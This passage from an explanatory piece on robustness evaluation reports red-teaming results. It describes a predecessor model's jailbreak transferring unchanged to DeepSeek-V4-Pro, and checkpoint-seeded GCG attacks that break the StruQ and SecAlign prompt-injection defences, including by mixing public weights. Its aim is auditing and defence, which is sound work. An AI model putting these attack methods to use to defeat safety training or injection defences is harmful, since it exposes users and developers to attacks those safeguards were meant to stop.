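A hundred steps of Auto-PGD removed 89% of the detections, while ten steps of plain PGD removed 29%. Both attacks minimised the detector's total confidence, and Auto-PGD did so more effectively, which is stronger evidence of useful gradients than the failed transfer. Auto-PGD left a slightly higher accuracy than PGD, at 0.056, which was also a reason to suspect partial masking, but neither attack was designed to minimise accuracy. Repeating the attack with several substitute gradients, as *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* does, would test for masking more directly.

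### Old jailbreaks on new versions

Transfer can also show whether a known weakness extends to related models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. The model refused every direct harmful request. FAR.AI then tried a jailbreak written for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. The jailbreak worked on 100% of the requests without any change.

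The refusals rule out the possibility that this figure includes requests the model would have answered anyway. The jailbreak needed only an ordinary user's access and, by FAR.AI's estimate, about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took longer to develop and needed more control over the model's input, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The transferred attack showed that whatever DeepSeek had changed between versions had not removed a publicly known weakness, though it wasn't needed to prove that the model was vulnerable.

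Replaying old jailbreaks is therefore an easy first test of any new version. Passing it is weak evidence of safety, since a developer can train a model to refuse a known prompt without fixing the underlying weakness. If the model fails and its weights are already public, the developer can't patch the copies people have downloaded.

### Checkpoints from a defence's own training

Developers have the checkpoints saved while they fine-tuned the defence into the model, and these are related models that outsiders usually lack. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) use such checkpoints to audit StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions planted in the data it reads.

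The audit begins with an early checkpoint, which is still easy to attack. Once the search finds a string that works, it uses that string as the starting point for the next checkpoint, and so on up to the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar parameters, so a string that works on one is probably close to a string that works on the next. Ordinary GCG starts from a row of exclamation marks, which may be far from any string that works on the defended model.

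On a Llama 3 model with SecAlign, 500 steps of ordinary GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 test cases. Yang and colleagues' checkpoint method reached success rates of up to 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ across the three models they tested. Extra computation doesn't explain the difference, because ordinary GCG improved only slightly when they gave it the same total number of steps. A lenient judge doesn't explain it either, because the attack's goal was to make the model begin its reply with a particular word. That goal is narrow, but the method still succeeded in 80% of 20 cases with a more varied set of injected instructions, compared with 15% for ordinary GCG.

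Real attackers don't have the checkpoints used in the audit, so Yang and colleagues tested in two ways whether the audit overstates the danger. When the original and defended weights are both public, an attacker can make artificial checkpoints by mixing them in different proportions. With 51 such mixtures, the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 cases.

They also looked for a single string that would work on many prompts, and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer Llama base and an updated version of the defence. The string found through the checkpoints succeeded on 63.9% of prompts without further optimisation, and on 78.3% after five more GCG steps on the new model. A string from ordinary GCG succeeded on none, even after 5,000 more steps. The new model's gradients were evidently usable from a good starting point, so ordinary GCG failed because of where it began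 its search.

Strings prepared on defended Mistral and Qwen models also failed on every prompt. A tester who had used only those surrogates, or only ordinary GCG on the defended Llama 3, would have seen no transfer to a model that one fixed string could break nearly two thirds of the time.
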